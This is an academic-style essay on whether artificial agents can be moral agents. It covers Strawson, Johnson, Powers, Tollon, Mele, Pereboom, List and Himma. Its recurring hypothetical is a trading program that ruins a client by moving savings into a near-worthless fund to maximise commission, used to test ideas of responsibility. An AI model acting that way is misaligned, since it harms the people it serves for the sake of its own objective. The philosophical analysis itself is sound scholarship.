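# Moral agency, internal mental states and the responsibility of artificial agents

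## Holding people responsible, and the argument in dispute

A moral agent is a being that can do right or wrong and whose acts can be morally attributed to it. Competent adult humans are the clearest case. An artificial agent is a system built by people, such as a robot or a piece of software, that acts on its surroundings without step-by-step human direction. Philosophers have disagreed for decades about whether an artificial agent could be a moral agent.

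Suppose a broker at an investment firm moves a client's savings into a fund that she knows to be nearly worthless, because the sale earns her a bonus, and the client loses the money. At another firm, a trading program with authority over customers' accounts makes the same transfer, because the fund's commission raises the figure that its designers set it to maximise, and a client loses the same amount. The broker's client resents her, her colleagues think badly of her, and she may come to feel guilty. The program's client may swear at the screen, but he soon directs his serious anger at whoever wrote the program, sold it or left it running. *Moral Encounters of the Artificial Kind* (Fabio Tollon, 2019), a thesis that defends moral agency for machines, describes the same reaction in people whose smartphones fail. They get angry with the phone, but on reflection they say that it malfunctioned,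 not that it misbehaved.

Many philosophers justify the difference in treatment by saying that the broker knew what she was doing and meant to do it, while the program made its transfer without knowledge or intention. They hold that only a being with internal mental states of its own can be a moral agent, which we may call the mental-state view. Critics reply that nobody can apply this test to machines without also raising doubts about whether humans pass it, and that such doubts threaten the practice of holding one another responsible. Whether this reply works depends on what it means by "moral agent", "responsible" and "mental state".

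### Agency, responsibility and two kinds of mental state

Moral agency differs from moral patiency. A moral patient is a being that others can wrong, so a dog that its owner beats is a patient, whether or not it is also an agent. Definitions of a moral agent vary in how much they require. Tollon counts any entity that can in principle be a source of moral action as a moral agent. In their review of the debate about machines, *A Normative Approach to Artificial Moral Agency*, Behdadi and Munthe (2020) describe the artificial moral agent as an entity able to do wrong and "possibly" to bear responsibility for it. The word "possibly" reflects a disagreement among philosophers about whether a moral agent must be open to blame.

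Responsibility has more than one sense. *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, warns that the concept overlaps with accountability, liability, blameworthiness, the duties of a role and plain causation. Two senses matter most for the dispute about machines. An act is attributable to an agent when others can credit it to that agent as the agent's own. An agent is accountable for an act when others may blame or sanction the agent for it, or call on the agent to answer for it. An act can be attributable to an agent who is not fully accountable for it. When an eight-year-old lies about a broken window, the lie is hers and her parents rightly tell her off, but they do not hold her to account as they would an adult.

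Tollon uses the case of children to explain a similar distinction, which he takes from Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders, two early defenders of artificial moral agency. They separate identifying an entity as the source of a moral outcome from evaluating it as a responsible agent. Being a source requires less than attributability does, though. Tollon is willing to call a police dog a moral agent when it attacks an innocent person, because it brought about a moral harm, but many people who accept that the dog caused the injury would not attribute a wrong to it. Floridi and Sanders also use "accountable" for the mere source of a harm, which is close to the opposite of the usual sense, and Tollon himself finds their terms confusing.

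According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most analyses of responsibility include at least three conditions. The person must be causally connected to the outcome, must know and be able to weigh the likely consequences, and must be free to choose. On an ordinary reading of her story, the broker meets all three. The program clearly meets the causal condition, but whether it "knows" or "chooses" anything depends on what those words require, and in particular on whether they require mental states.

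The broker believed that the fund was nearly worthless, wanted her bonus and intended to make the sale. Philosophers call such states intentional, meaning that they are about something. In this technical sense, believing that the shop shuts at six is an intentional state, even though it does not require doing anything "on purpose".

Phenomenal consciousness is felt experience. A being has it if, in Thomas Nagel's phrase, there is something it is like to be that being. Beliefs and feelings often occur together in humans, but they are distinct. Someone in dreamless sleep feels nothing but still believes that Paris is in France. So a person could consistently hold that some machine has beliefs and goals but no phenomenal consciousness.

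Much of the literature conflates having intentional states with being conscious. Deborah Johnson, a leading critic of artificial moral agency, requires that an agent's act come from its own beliefs, desires and other intentional states. Behdadi and Munthe label that condition "rationality and consciousness", and Tollon reads Johnson as making phenomenal consciousness necessary for moral agency. Neither reading follows from the wording of her condition. Some philosophers make a further claim that could support these readings. Semler (2025) cites Batya Friedman and Peter Kahn for the view that intentionality requires a being to experience psychological states. That is a substantive claim about minds and needs its own argument. Behdadi and Munthe conclude from their review that confusion over key concepts leaves it unclear which positions in the debate conflict and whether the opponents are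 addressing the same question.

### Strawson on resentment, excuse and exemption

All sides in this dispute appeal to the practice of holding people responsible. The classic description of that practice is *Freedom and Resentment*, a lecture by the British philosopher P. F. Strawson (1962) that has nothing to do with machines. It tries to reconcile two camps in the argument about determinism, roughly the thesis that earlier causes fix everything that happens, including human choices. (Strawson says that he does not know exactly what the thesis is.) The people he calls optimists think that blame and punishment would still be justified if determinism were true, because they would still regulate behaviour in useful ways. His pessimists answer that usefulness is the wrong sort of basis, because punishment is just only if the person deserves it, and desert requires a freedom that determinism rules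 out. *Strawson's Account of Morality and Its Implications for Central Themes* (De Mesel and Cuypers, 2024) ranks the lecture among the most influential papers of twentieth-century analytic philosophy.

Strawson begins with what people feel in ordinary dealings with one another, rather than with punishment and official condemnation. He observes that if someone treads on my hand by accident while trying to help me, it may hurt as much as if he had done it out of contempt, but only the contempt will make me feel a certain kind of resentment. Similarly, a benefit calls for gratitude when someone meant it for me, but not when it was a side effect of another plan. Strawson calls these responses reactive attitudes. They are reactions to the good will, ill will or indifference that people show in their actions, and they reflect a demand that others show some degree of regard.

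The reactive attitudes take three forms. Resentment and gratitude are personal, felt by the person whom the act harmed or helped. Indignation is their impersonal counterpart, which a bystander can feel on behalf of a stranger. Guilt, remorse and the sense of obligation are directed at oneself. Strawson thinks the three belong together in human nature. He calls someone who resents every slight to himself but never feels indignation for anyone else "a kind of moral solipsist". In the example of the investment firms, the broker's client resents her, her colleagues disapprove of her, and she feels guilty.

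Strawson sorts the pleas that can dispel resentment into two groups, which later writers call excuses and exemptions. An excuse, such as "He didn't mean to", "He hadn't realised", "He was pushed" or "They left him no alternative", concerns a single act. It shows that the injury was compatible with the regard the injured person was owed, and it leaves the offender's standing as a responsible agent unchanged. If the broker moved the money because a colleague had given her forged accounts, her client may stop resenting her for the loss, but he can still demand honesty from her and will resent any later lie.

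An exemption concerns the person. Strawson mentions someone who "wasn't himself" because he was under great strain or acting on a hypnotist's suggestion. He considers two other cases more important, the young child and the adult whose mind is deranged by severe illness, and adds the person who has no moral sense and feels no guilt or remorse. When we see people in one of these ways, we suspend the ordinary demand we make of them, for a time or altogether. Resentment fades because the whole family of attitudes it belongs to has become inappropriate, and to that extent we no longer see the person as a morally responsible agent.

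When people suspend the reactive attitudes towards someone, they take what Strawson calls the objective attitude. They see the other person as someone to manage, treat, cure or train, or perhaps just to avoid. They can still feel fear, pity and even some kinds of love, but not resentment, gratitude or forgiveness, and they can at most pretend to quarrel or reason with the person. The boundary is not sharp. Parents move gradually from training a small child towards holding an older one responsible, and at any moment their attitude is a compromise between the two. People can also take the objective attitude to normal adults, out of curiosity, for reasons of policy or as a refuge from "the strains of involvement", though Strawson thinks they cannot keep it up for long.

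The engineers who examine the faulty trading program take a similar attitude to it. They ask how it works, what it will do next and how to stop it. Nobody offers an excuse for the program, because nobody had made a demand of it that would call for one. Strawson did not discuss whether this attitude is right for every possible machine, and his distinction does not settle the question. Under his distinction, though, excluding machines from moral agency means exempting them as a class, so the exclusion needs the kind of reason that justifies an exemption.

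Strawson then applies the two groups of pleas to determinism. He argues that determinism provides no universal excuse, because it does not imply that everyone who causes an injury was ignorant, was pushed or had overriding reasons. It also provides no universal exemption of the familiar sort, because abnormality cannot be everybody's condition. The remaining possibility is that believing in determinism should lead people to take the objective attitude to everyone, always. Strawson calls this practically inconceivable for beings like us. To those who ask whether it would still be rational, he replies that commitment to ordinary interpersonal attitudes is part of the framework of human life, and is not open to review in the way that particular cases within the framework are. He adds that if people could choose, they would have to weigh what human life would gain and lose, and the truth of determinism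 would have no bearing on that.

He therefore reaches his most quoted conclusion, that the framework of attitudes as a whole "neither calls for, nor permits, an external 'rational' justification". He compares it with induction, the habit of forming beliefs about the unobserved from what one has observed. People did not adopt induction for a reason and could not give it up, but they can and do improve their standards for using it. The practice of blame likewise leaves plenty of room for criticism from within. A society may find that it blames the mentally ill too readily, or that some punishment does no good, and change its ways.

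Readers disagree about how Strawson supports this conclusion. Hieronymi's book *Freedom, Resentment, and the Metaphysics of Morals* describes two common interpretations. On one, he relies on the psychological claim that people cannot give up the reactive attitudes across the board. On the other, he makes the conceptual point that no one can support or challenge the whole of a practice with notions that the practice itself constitutes. Hieronymi argues that neither interpretation prepares a reader for what the text contains. McGeer (2014) finds an avowedly consequentialist strand in the lecture alongside its appeals to human nature and everyday practice, so that the effects of holding people responsible form part of the defence. The text gives this reading some support, since Strawson says near the end that the optimist's view is right once it is modified radically enough. In his modified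 version, he allows facts about efficacy to count for or against particular practices, but insists that the practices express human attitudes and are not merely devices for regulating conduct.

### The argument from human agency to machine agency

The argument that critics bring against the mental-state view starts from this practice. Its full form has four steps.

1. The practices through which people hold one another responsible presuppose that most adult humans are moral agents.
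2. An account of moral agency that implies otherwise undermines those practices.
3. Any test that excludes artificial agents also excludes humans, or leaves people unable to show that humans pass.
4. So any account that denies moral agency to artificial agents undermines the practices.

Tollon states the first two steps in a passage about Johnson. He writes that she understandably takes human beings as the model case of moral agents, because most people consider most humans to be moral agents. He adds that an account contradicting this assumption would seriously undermine the conventional understanding of moral agency, along with "our conventional ways of holding each other responsible". A few pages later he says that any acceptable theory of moral agency must at least preserve the status of human beings as moral agents. This can be called the preservation requirement. Tollon credits the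 same idea to Floridi and Sanders.

The requirement is modest, and hardly anyone in the debate would reject it. It concerns most adult humans, so an account can exclude newborns or adults with severe delusions without violating it. The practice of holding people responsible already exempts them. The requirement also does not assume any theory of what makes the rest of us moral agents. Johnson accepts it as readily as her critics do, since she bases her conditions on the human case.

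"Undermines" in step 2 is better read as a claim about consistency than as a prediction about behaviour. A theory on which no human is a moral agent conflicts with what people take for granted whenever they resent or forgive, so someone who held the theory could not also regard those responses as fitting. This conflict counts against the theory at least as much as against the practice, which is how Tollon uses it. If step 2 instead predicted that people would stop blaming and thanking one another once such a theory was published, Strawson would give strong grounds for doubting it. He did not think that even a general belief in determinism would have that effect.

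Steps 1 and 2 rule out only accounts that exclude humans. Suppose a theorist bases moral agency on a capacity that nearly all adult humans have and no machine has. Her account would satisfy the preservation requirement and still deny moral agency to every artificial agent, including the trading program. The broker would still count as a moral agent, and people could go on blaming brokers as before. Denying moral agency to machines therefore does not undermine human moral agency unless something links the two.

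Step 3, which one can call the parity premise, fills that role. Tollon defends a version of it against Johnson in the thesis. The abstract of his later article, *Do others mind?* (2021), argues similarly that accounts requiring internal mental states run into the problem of other minds, and that philosophers should therefore replace them with a functional account, on which moral agency consists in observable capacities. His conclusion is narrower than step 4. He argues that the mental-state requirement fails and that the functional account allows for artificial moral agents, but he says explicitly that he does not claim that existing systems must bear moral responsibility. He is therefore arguing against philosophers who deny in principle that a machine could be a moral agent, not against those who think that today's machines fall short but some future machine might not.

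Taken literally, the parity premise is also too strong. The test "has human parents" excludes every machine and no adult human, and anyone can check who passes. Defenders of the premise must mean only tests for something relevant to responsibility, and they would say that species membership alone is not relevant. When Tollon complains that the usual tests are "anthropocentric", the objection is that the theorist has written a human feature into the definition without explaining why it should matter morally. The restricted premise is then a claim about each serious candidate: belief and desire, felt experience, free choice, and independence from a designer.

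The premise also offers two alternatives, and step 2 directly covers only the first. If a test excludes humans, the account behind it implies that humans are not moral agents, so step 2 applies. If a test only leaves people unable to show that humans pass, the account does not imply that humans fail. To reach step 4 from this second alternative, a defender has to widen step 2 to say that an account also undermines the practices when it makes human moral agency impossible to establish. This is a separate claim about how much proof the practice of blame requires.

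The argument must also use "moral agent" in the same sense throughout. The practices in step 1 include resentment, blame and punishment, so the humans in question are accountable agents. If the machines in step 4 are moral agents only in the sense that harm can originate with them, then the conclusion is no reason to blame a machine, and someone can accept it while denying that machines are accountable.

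Philosophers can defend the parity premise on three grounds. The first is the problem of other minds. Nobody can directly inspect another's mental states, so people ascribe them to one another on the evidence of behaviour, and a machine could in principle supply the same evidence. The second is a reply to Johnson's objection that computer systems, however independently they come to behave, will always be products of human behaviour, institutions and decisions. The reply is that humans also owe their characters and aims to parents, teachers and a society they did not choose. The third is the claim that no morally relevant feature separates all humans from all machines, since humans differ widely in reasoning, feeling and self-control, and machines also differ from one another.

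## The view that a moral act needs a mental state behind it

In *Computer systems* (2006), Johnson defends the version of the mental-state view that Tollon and other critics attack. She holds that a computer system can have a moral character without being a moral agent, and she thinks the two camps in the debate are arguing over a false choice. In her view, people who credit computers with moral agency are right about how much computers matter morally but wrong to treat them as independent actors. Those who deny it often assume that morality concerns only the humans who use computers.

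### Five conditions for a moral act

Johnson takes her conditions from action theory, the branch of philosophy that studies how an action differs from a mere movement. All behaviour has causes, but an action can also be explained by the person's reasons. We can explain why the broker moved the money by citing what she believed and wanted, whereas a sneeze has only causes. On the account Johnson adopts, people are responsible mainly for behaviour they intended, and behaviour counts as action, open to moral evaluation, when it meets five conditions. The table applies these conditions to the broker and the trading program.

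| Condition | The broker | The trading program |
|---|---|---|
| An internal state of beliefs, desires and other mental states, including an intending to act | She believes the fund is nearly worthless, wants her bonus and intends to make the sale | It holds data about the fund and a figure to maximise, but Johnson denies that these are mental states |
| An outward, bodily event | She presses the keys that move the money | The system sends the transfer order |
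| The internal state causes the outward event | Her intention leads her to press the keys | Its stored values and calculations produce the order |
| An outward effect | The money leaves the account | The money leaves the account |
| An effect on a moral patient | The client loses his savings | The client loses his savings |

Johnson thinks that computers plausibly meet every condition except the one about mental states. They have bodies in the relevant sense, since changes inside them alter screens, sounds and other machines. These effects can hurt people, as when a signal turns off a life-support machine. She even says that a computer's internal states are "rationally directed" at producing its outward behaviour. She acknowledges that contrasting internal states with outward behaviour may beg the question against non-human agents, because the contrast comes from the old distinction between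 mind and body. But she decides that it does no harm here, because people distinguish inside from outside in computers roughly as they do in humans.

She denies that computers have mental states. She regards talk of a program "believing" something as a metaphor, and she thinks that stretching the word "mental" to cover it would blur what moral agency is. A program may model moral thinking without engaging in it. She adds that even if a computer's states counted as mental, the computer would still lack an intending to act that arises from its own freedom.

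To show what an intending contributes, Johnson describes two men, John and Jack. Both think that a woman called Mary is about to do something reprehensible, both want her to stop, and both have a gun at hand. John shoots her and Jack does not. Their shared beliefs and desires cannot explain the difference. Johnson says that John formed an intending to act and Jack did not, and that John's intending came from his freedom.

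Johnson considers the reply that some computers are also non-deterministic, meaning that their present state and input do not determine what they do next. Defenders of machine agency offer neural networks as examples because these systems learn to behave in ways that their programmers cannot foresee or understand. However, a system can be unpredictable without being non-deterministic. Johnson answers that these computers may be free in some sense, but that we have no way of knowing whether they are free in the way that humans are. This answer does not support her conclusion that computers "can never be" independent moral agents, because not knowing whether they have human freedom does not rule it out. That conclusion has to rest on her denial that computers have mental states or on her claims about where they come from.

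### Moral entities and borrowed intentionality

Johnson denies that computers have mental states but says that they have "intentionality". In her list of conditions, an intentional state is a mental state, but an artefact's intentionality means that its makers have set it up to respond to certain inputs with certain outputs. A search engine is directed at the words users type and the pages it returns, although its programmers did not specify each result. This directedness comes from its designers, and the engine does nothing until a user supplies a query and a purpose. Philosophers call such intentionality derived, in contrast with the original intentionality of a person's own thoughts.

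Johnson's account of computers as moral entities rests on the idea that people design them to turn input into output. A stick also turns input into output, since it will strike a rock if someone swings it, but nobody designed the stick to do so. Designers could have made an artefact differently, and what they chose to make affects what people can do to one another. Johnson uses the example of a landmine that kills a child many years after the war in which soldiers laid it. The child's step triggers the explosion, and neither the designers nor the soldiers intended to kill that child. Still, she says, the mine differs from a falling rock because its designers made it explode under any sufficient weight and soldiers chose the field, so the death results from their intentions together with the way the mine works.

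Johnson then extends the analysis to a program that searches the internet for vulnerable computers and plants a worm in each, learning which methods work best. After a while neither its designer nor its user knows exactly how it operates. In Johnson's view this changes nothing essential, because the program still learns in the way its designer programmed it to learn. Their ignorance shows only that they took a risk. She holds that designer, artefact and user act together, and that moral evaluation should cover all three. She also has a practical reason for insisting on this. If people come to see computers as agents in their own right, they may lose sight of the humans who build and deploy them, and may start to think that technology develops by its own logic. This worry is reasonable, but it concerns the effects of calling computers agents, and it would be just as pressing if some of them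 really were agents.

The philosopher Thomas Powers worked with Johnson on the account of action that she uses, but later used it to reach the opposite conclusion. In *On the Moral Agency of Computers*, Powers (2013) agrees that an agent must act from its own reasons and that these consist of intentional states. He also accepts that every artefact has what he calls external intentionality. For example, the shape of a shovel's handle is about the human hand, which is why a badly designed handle can fail to fit. But he argues that some computers could also have internal intentional states, which belong to the system and cause what it does. He borrows two examples from Herbert Simon, a pioneer of artificial intelligence. A self-navigating vehicle creates symbols for features of the landscape and steers by them, and a chess program represents the board position and picks moves to win.

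Powers considers the objection that nobody will find a reason in a computer's circuits, and replies that nobody will find one among a person's neurons either. A brain scan might explain someone's strange behaviour to a neuroscientist, but it would not give the person's reasons for it. Reasons belong to a different level of explanation from circuits or cells. This answers the objection, but it does not show that any computer has reasons, and Powers describes his account as partly speculative.

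Simon's vehicle gives some reason to doubt that all of a computer's intentionality is borrowed from its makers. The designers gave the vehicle the capacity to form symbols, but none of them wrote the symbol that stands for the bend now in front of it. The vehicle formed that symbol from its surroundings, using its sensors. Its goal of staying on the road comes more clearly from the designers. Similarly, the trading program works out from market data which fund pays the highest commission, but its designers decided that it should pursue commissions. So the claim that a machine's intentionality comes from its makers is more plausible for its aims than for its information about the world.

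### Traffic lights and three kinds of artefact agency

A traffic light and a police officer can perform the same function, controlling a junction, but they are not morally the same. Tollon traces this comparison to Johnson and Miller's *Un-making artificial moral agents* (2008) and to Johnson's later work with Merel Noorman. Johnson and Miller support the point by distinguishing scientific models, which scientists test against the world they are supposed to represent, from operational models, which engineers judge by their results. A trading program can make excellent trades without representing how a human trader thinks. Calling it a moral agent because it does the trader's job would reduce morality to function, which Johnson and Miller reject.

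The comparison between the officer and the traffic light is persuasive partly because a traffic light does so little. The officer can let an ambulance through, notice a child who has stepped off the kerb and explain afterwards why she stopped the buses. An ordinary traffic light can do none of this, so even a philosopher who cared only about observable abilities would distinguish the two. To see what difference mental states make, we would have to compare the officer with a system that did all these things equally well. Many people would still hesitate to blame such a system, but they would be less obviously right.

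Johnson and Noorman (2014), whose scheme Tollon describes at length, distinguish three ways in which an artefact might be an agent:

- **Causal agency.** The artefact makes a substantial difference to what happens, always in combination with what humans do. Tollon's example is the equipment that controls a spacecraft's orientation in orbit, far away from the engineers who built it.
- **Surrogate agency.** The artefact acts on someone's behalf, much as a lawyer acts for a client. Investors used to telephone a stockbroker to buy shares, and now a trading platform carries out the order without a human directing each step. Johnson and Noorman treat the likeness to a human representative as a useful analogy. They hold that the intentions of the programmers still determine what the system can do.
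- **Autonomous agency.** Engineers call a system autonomous when it operates without human control. In moral philosophy, an autonomous being is one that freely chooses how to act, and Johnson and Noorman argue that only for such a being does it make sense to have rules about how it ought to behave.

Johnson and Noorman can accept that the investment firm's trading program is a causal agent and a surrogate, and that it is autonomous in the engineers' sense. But they warn that people confuse this sense of autonomy with the moral one, so that a system that needs no operator comes to seem like one that chooses. The warning is sound, and it shows that the dispute is mostly about whether anything short of free choice could make a machine a moral agent, since the two sides can agree about what machines do.

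### The charge of circularity

Tollon objects that Johnson never explains why only acts with mental states behind them can be moral acts. He says she assumes this because humans are moral agents and have such states. He concludes that her argument is circular. On his reading, she argues that computers are not moral agents because they perform no moral actions, and that they perform no moral actions because they are not moral agents.

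Johnson does not argue for the second half of that circle. She denies that computers perform moral actions because they lack mental states and intendings to act. If that is true, her conclusion follows from her conditions, and she never uses the conclusion to support them. A fairer charge is that she gives the mental-state condition too little independent support. She acknowledges that she aims to use the traditional conception of moral agency, not to demonstrate it, and she writes that philosophers have always presumed that the internal states must be mental.

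Her defenders can reply that starting from a clear case is an ordinary method in philosophy. Tollon uses it himself in the preservation requirement. One broker sells the fund knowing that it is nearly worthless, another sells it after a colleague has shown her forged accounts, and a third sells it by hitting the wrong key when someone jogs her arm. The clients lose the same amount each time, but we blame the brokers differently because of what each believed and intended. Strawson's excuses, such as "He hadn't realised" and "He didn't mean to", also describe someone's state of mind. A theorist can conclude from such cases that mental states matter to moral assessment without assuming anything about computers.

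The cases of the three brokers show that beliefs and intentions matter when we judge humans, but they do not show that nothing else could play the same part in a different kind of being. Someone who had only ever seen birds might find that those with working wings fly and those with broken wings do not, and conclude that nothing can fly without flapping. Her evidence would be good and her reasoning would not be circular, but she would be wrong, because aeroplanes fly without flapping. She would have learned how birds fly, and would need a further argument to show that there was no other way to fly.

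Johnson begins such an argument by saying that moral agency is impossible where an explanation in terms of reasons is impossible. This is a much better basis for the condition than resemblance to humans, because it connects the condition to what moral criticism is for. Telling someone that she should not have sold the fund would be pointless if considerations about the client could never have affected what she did. The argument depends on whether only a being with mental states can act for reasons, and whether a computer could have such states. Powers answers that some future computers will have states that qualify. Tollon's appeal to the problem of other minds and his functional account are separate challenges that don't depend on the charge of circularity.

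### The argument from design and its parity reply

Johnson objects that computers will always be products of human decisions, which Behdadi and Munthe call the independence argument. They read her as saying that being designed by a moral agent undermines a system's claim to agency, even if the system has every other feature that agency needs. Her examples suggest another reading, that the problem is the system's connection to human action while it operates, rather than its origin. On this reading, the worm program is not an agent by itself because whatever it does is part of something its designer and user are doing.

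The usual reply to the claim about origins is that humans have makers too. Powers compares a computer's programming with a child's DNA and upbringing. Parents supply the blueprint and many of the later instructions, yet the child grows up to have her own intentional states and to act for moral reasons. He expects that future computers will likewise never be independent of their blueprint, but doubts that it will entirely determine them. Floridi and Sanders, quoted by Behdadi and Munthe, add that software often has no single author whose intentions it could carry out. Teams write it, managers shape it, and it may include ready-made components of uncertain origin. Some programs adapt after release, and others are generated by other programs. Behdadi and Munthe present the reply as a reductio, since a condition that excludes machines because they owe their character to others would also exclude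 humans.

The reply works against the bare claim that an agent cannot owe its character to outside causes, since everyone does. But ordinary parents do not choose their child's genes one by one, and they rarely raise a child to bring about a particular act thirty years later. The designers of the trading program chose the figure it maximises because they wanted the behaviour that would follow. To see whether this difference matters, we need to compare the program with a person whom somebody designed for a purpose. Philosophers of free will have invented several such people to test whether responsibility is compatible with determinism.

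In *Free Will and Luck* (2006), Alfred Mele imagines a goddess, Diana, who lives in a deterministic universe and wants a certain event to occur in thirty years' time. She knows all the laws of nature and the complete state of the world, so she can work out which zygote, placed in a woman called Mary, will grow into a man who brings the event about. She assembles that zygote atom by atom. The man, Ernie, grows up sane, rational and self-controlled, and thirty years later he deliberates and does what Diana planned. Some readers feel that Ernie is not responsible for his act, since Diana settled it before his birth. The next step in the argument is that Ernie does not differ in any way that matters to responsibility from other people in a deterministic universe, whose acts the past and the laws of nature also settled. If that is right and Ernie is not responsible, nobody in such a universe is.

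Derk Pereboom reaches a similar conclusion in *Living Without Free Will* (2001) through four cases. In each, a man called Plum commits a murder for selfish reasons after thinking it over in the ordinary way. In the first case, neuroscientists control his reasoning directly. In the second, they programmed him at the start of his life to reason selfishly. In the third, his family and community trained him to do so when he was too young to resist. In the fourth, he is an ordinary man in a deterministic world. Pereboom claims that Plum is not responsible in the first case and that no difference between one case and the next could make him responsible. He concludes that Plum is not responsible in the fourth case either.

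Philosophers can respond to the cases of Ernie and Plum in three ways, and only one of them helps the argument from design. Sceptics such as Pereboom accept that neither the designed man nor the ordinary man is responsible. On that view machines are not responsible either, but only because causation rules out responsibility for everyone. Other philosophers hold that both men are responsible because both can reason, control themselves and respond to moral considerations, so being designed does not rule out responsibility. The third response, which would exclude machines but not ordinary humans, is that Ernie is not responsible but his ordinary neighbour is, and that Diana's purpose makes the difference.

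This is hard to defend. Suppose that a bolt of lightning, rather than the goddess Diana, had assembled the same zygote. Ernie would have had the same character, gone through the same deliberation and performed the same act. Since nothing about him or his life would be different, it is hard to see how he could be responsible in one case but not the other. Diana's plan clearly does change her own position, because we can blame her for what she arranged. Similarly, the designers of the trading program can be at fault for its aim whether or not the program is an agent.

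Origins could also matter in a subtler way, through how an agent came to have its values. Philosophers disagree about whether this is relevant to responsibility. On non-historical accounts, such as Harry Frankfurt's, responsibility depends on how an agent's desires fit together now. If the broker wants the bonus, and on reflection wants to be moved by that desire, it makes no difference where the desire came from. In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza defend a historical account, on which responsible agents must have made the mechanisms that produce their actions their own. People normally do this while growing up, as they come to see themselves as fair targets for the reactive attitudes. Mele has proposed a different historical condition, on which people may not be responsible for values that someone implanted in them by bypassing their capacity to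 control their own mental lives.

Suppose surgeons operate on an honest broker overnight and she wakes up greedy. A historical account of responsibility can excuse her first fraudulent sale, but a non-historical account may not if she now wholeheartedly approves of her greed. On a non-historical account, the trading program's origin is also irrelevant, and if the program is not responsible, that is because of something it lacks now, such as the ability to reflect on its aim. On Fischer and Ravizza's account, it is not responsible because it never went through anything like the process by which people make their motives their own. The ordinary broker did, since she had years to question the attitudes to money she grew up with. Ordinary adults therefore pass a relevant test that the program fails, even though both came from causes outside themselves.

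Design therefore gives the parity premise only limited support. If having a maker, even one with a plan, is enough by itself to disqualify a machine, it also disqualifies Ernie. But some tests concerned with an agent's past may still treat humans and machines differently. A historical test would not exclude all machines, however. The broker who left the operating theatre this morning would fail it, while a machine that had revised its aims over years of criticism might pass.

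The comparison with parents does not directly answer Johnson's claim that computers never act alone. Few people would say that a grown woman's parents take part in her frauds, but Johnson could say that a program's designer and user do take part in what it does, and for the landmine this is convincing. Still, acting with others does not stop someone from being a moral agent. A soldier who lays a mine acts together with the officer who gave the order and the company that made the weapon, and he is still a moral agent. If the mine is not one, the reason has to be something that the soldier has and the mine lacks, so the argument again depends on mental states and freedom.

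### Freedom and determinism

Johnson says that the freedom behind an intending to act is "somewhat mysterious", but she thinks morality and accountability make sense only because human behaviour is non-deterministic in this way. Tollon, like Behdadi and Munthe, classifies her position as libertarianism about free will, the view that free will is incompatible with determinism and that humans have free will because determinism is false.

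Nobody has shown that human decisions are non-deterministic in the way that Johnson requires for moral agency. If they are not, her account implies that no human is a moral agent, and until the matter is settled, people cannot show that they are moral agents. Her doubt about whether computers have the right kind of non-determinism applies to humans as well, so the parity premise looks right for this condition.

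Her story about John and Jack also faces an old objection to libertarianism. If the two men are alike in everything that could explain a decision, and John shoots while Jack does not, the difference between them looks like luck. Adding indeterminism does not obviously give John more control over what he does. For the same reason, making some of the trading program's choices random would not bring it closer to moral agency. Johnson would agree, since she says that the freedom of a non-deterministic computer may not be the kind that matters, but she does not explain what the right kind is.

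In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, almost 60 per cent called themselves compatibilists, meaning that they think free will is compatible with determinism. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, cites the survey and develops a compatibilist account that could apply to machines. He takes three conditions to be jointly necessary and sufficient for free will. The system must be an intentional agent, which pursues goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires. It must have alternative possibilities to choose from. It must also have causal control over its actions, so that its intentional states make the difference to what it does.

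List proposes that we decide whether a system meets the conditions by considering how best to explain its behaviour. Economists explain what people buy by supposing that they have options, rank them and choose. If we cannot adequately explain a machine's behaviour without supposing the same about it, we have evidence that it really chooses. List borrows the method from Daniel Dennett, who proposed that anything we can predict well by treating it as an agent is an agent. Unlike Dennett, List treats the success of such explanations only as evidence of agency.

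List argues that a computer running on deterministic algorithms can still meet the condition about alternatives, because a system can be deterministic at one level of description and indeterministic at another. The complete physical state of a machine, down to each logic gate, may allow only one next step. A coarser description covers only what the machine represents and what it is trying to achieve. Many different physical states fit this description, and they may lead to different actions, so more than one action is possible at this level. List places choice at the coarser level, for humans as well as machines.

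His proposal suggests a less mysterious reading of John and Jack. The two men have the same beliefs and desires, and at that level of description either could shoot or hold back. Differences in their brains might determine what each man does. On this reading, Johnson could still say that people with the same beliefs and desires may act differently, without supposing that anything in nature is undetermined. But she would lose her reason for thinking that only humans have this freedom, because a description of a computer's goals and information may also leave several actions open. Incompatibilists will object that the ability that matters for blame is the ability to do otherwise given the exact state of one's brain, and that John still lacks it. Anyone who presses this objection has to accept that human responsibility depends on whether the laws of physics are deterministic.

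List denies free will to thermostats and chess computers because we can explain them at least as well without mentioning choice. This test is harder to apply to chess computers than it first appears. In principle, a chess program maps each position to a single move, but nobody can follow a strong program's calculation in practice, and spectators explain its moves by what it is trying to achieve. List suggests that we are justified in assuming agency when a system is so complex that other explanations are practically infeasible. That standard seems to depend partly on the skill of the people explaining the system, which fits badly with his claim that a system's capacities are real regardless of how anyone interprets them.

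The trading program might or might not count as an agent by List's criterion. If it follows a short rule, such as buying whichever fund pays the most commission, we can explain what it does without referring to choice. If it builds a detailed picture of markets and customers and plans several steps ahead, we may have to treat it as an agent to make sense of it. The philosopher Sven Nyholm has argued that we should see such systems as partners in collaborations that humans initiate, supervise and manage, which recalls Johnson's trio of designer, artefact and user. List answers that a system can make choices while it is active even if somebody else has to start it, and compares one waiting for its next instruction to a hibernating animal.

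Even a program that met all three conditions would not yet be a candidate for blame. List holds that moral responsibility requires a capacity for moral thought as well as free will. He thinks great apes probably have free will in his sense but largely lack this capacity. Likewise, the trading program could choose freely among funds without understanding why it is wrong to ruin a client.

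## Whether the mental states must be conscious

Several philosophers hold that a program with beliefs, goals and free choice still could not be a moral agent if it lacked phenomenal consciousness, because it could not understand morality or act for moral reasons. Others accept the rest of the mental-state view but deny that moral agency requires phenomenal consciousness.

### Free choice, understanding and the right reasons

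In *Artificial agency, consciousness, and the criteria for moral agency*, Himma (2009) begins with two conditions that he takes to be widely accepted. A moral agent must choose its acts freely, which means at least that it directly causes its own behaviour. A man does not freely choose to lash out if someone has injected him with a drug that makes him uncontrollably angry. A moral agent must also know right from wrong, and Himma divides this knowledge into four abilities. The agent must understand concepts such as "wrong" and "permissible", and grasp basic principles such as the one against intentionally harming people who have done nothing to warrant it. It must also notice which facts make a principle relevant, such as someone pointing a loaded gun at a person's head, and apply the principle correctly in clear cases.

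Himma acknowledges that these conditions do not explicitly require consciousness, but he argues that each presupposes it. In his view, only a being with inner experience can deliberate or understand, so artificial moral agency is possible only if machines can be conscious. He adds that praise and punishment make sense only for beings that can feel pride or shame, a claim about the purpose of blame rather than about choice or understanding.

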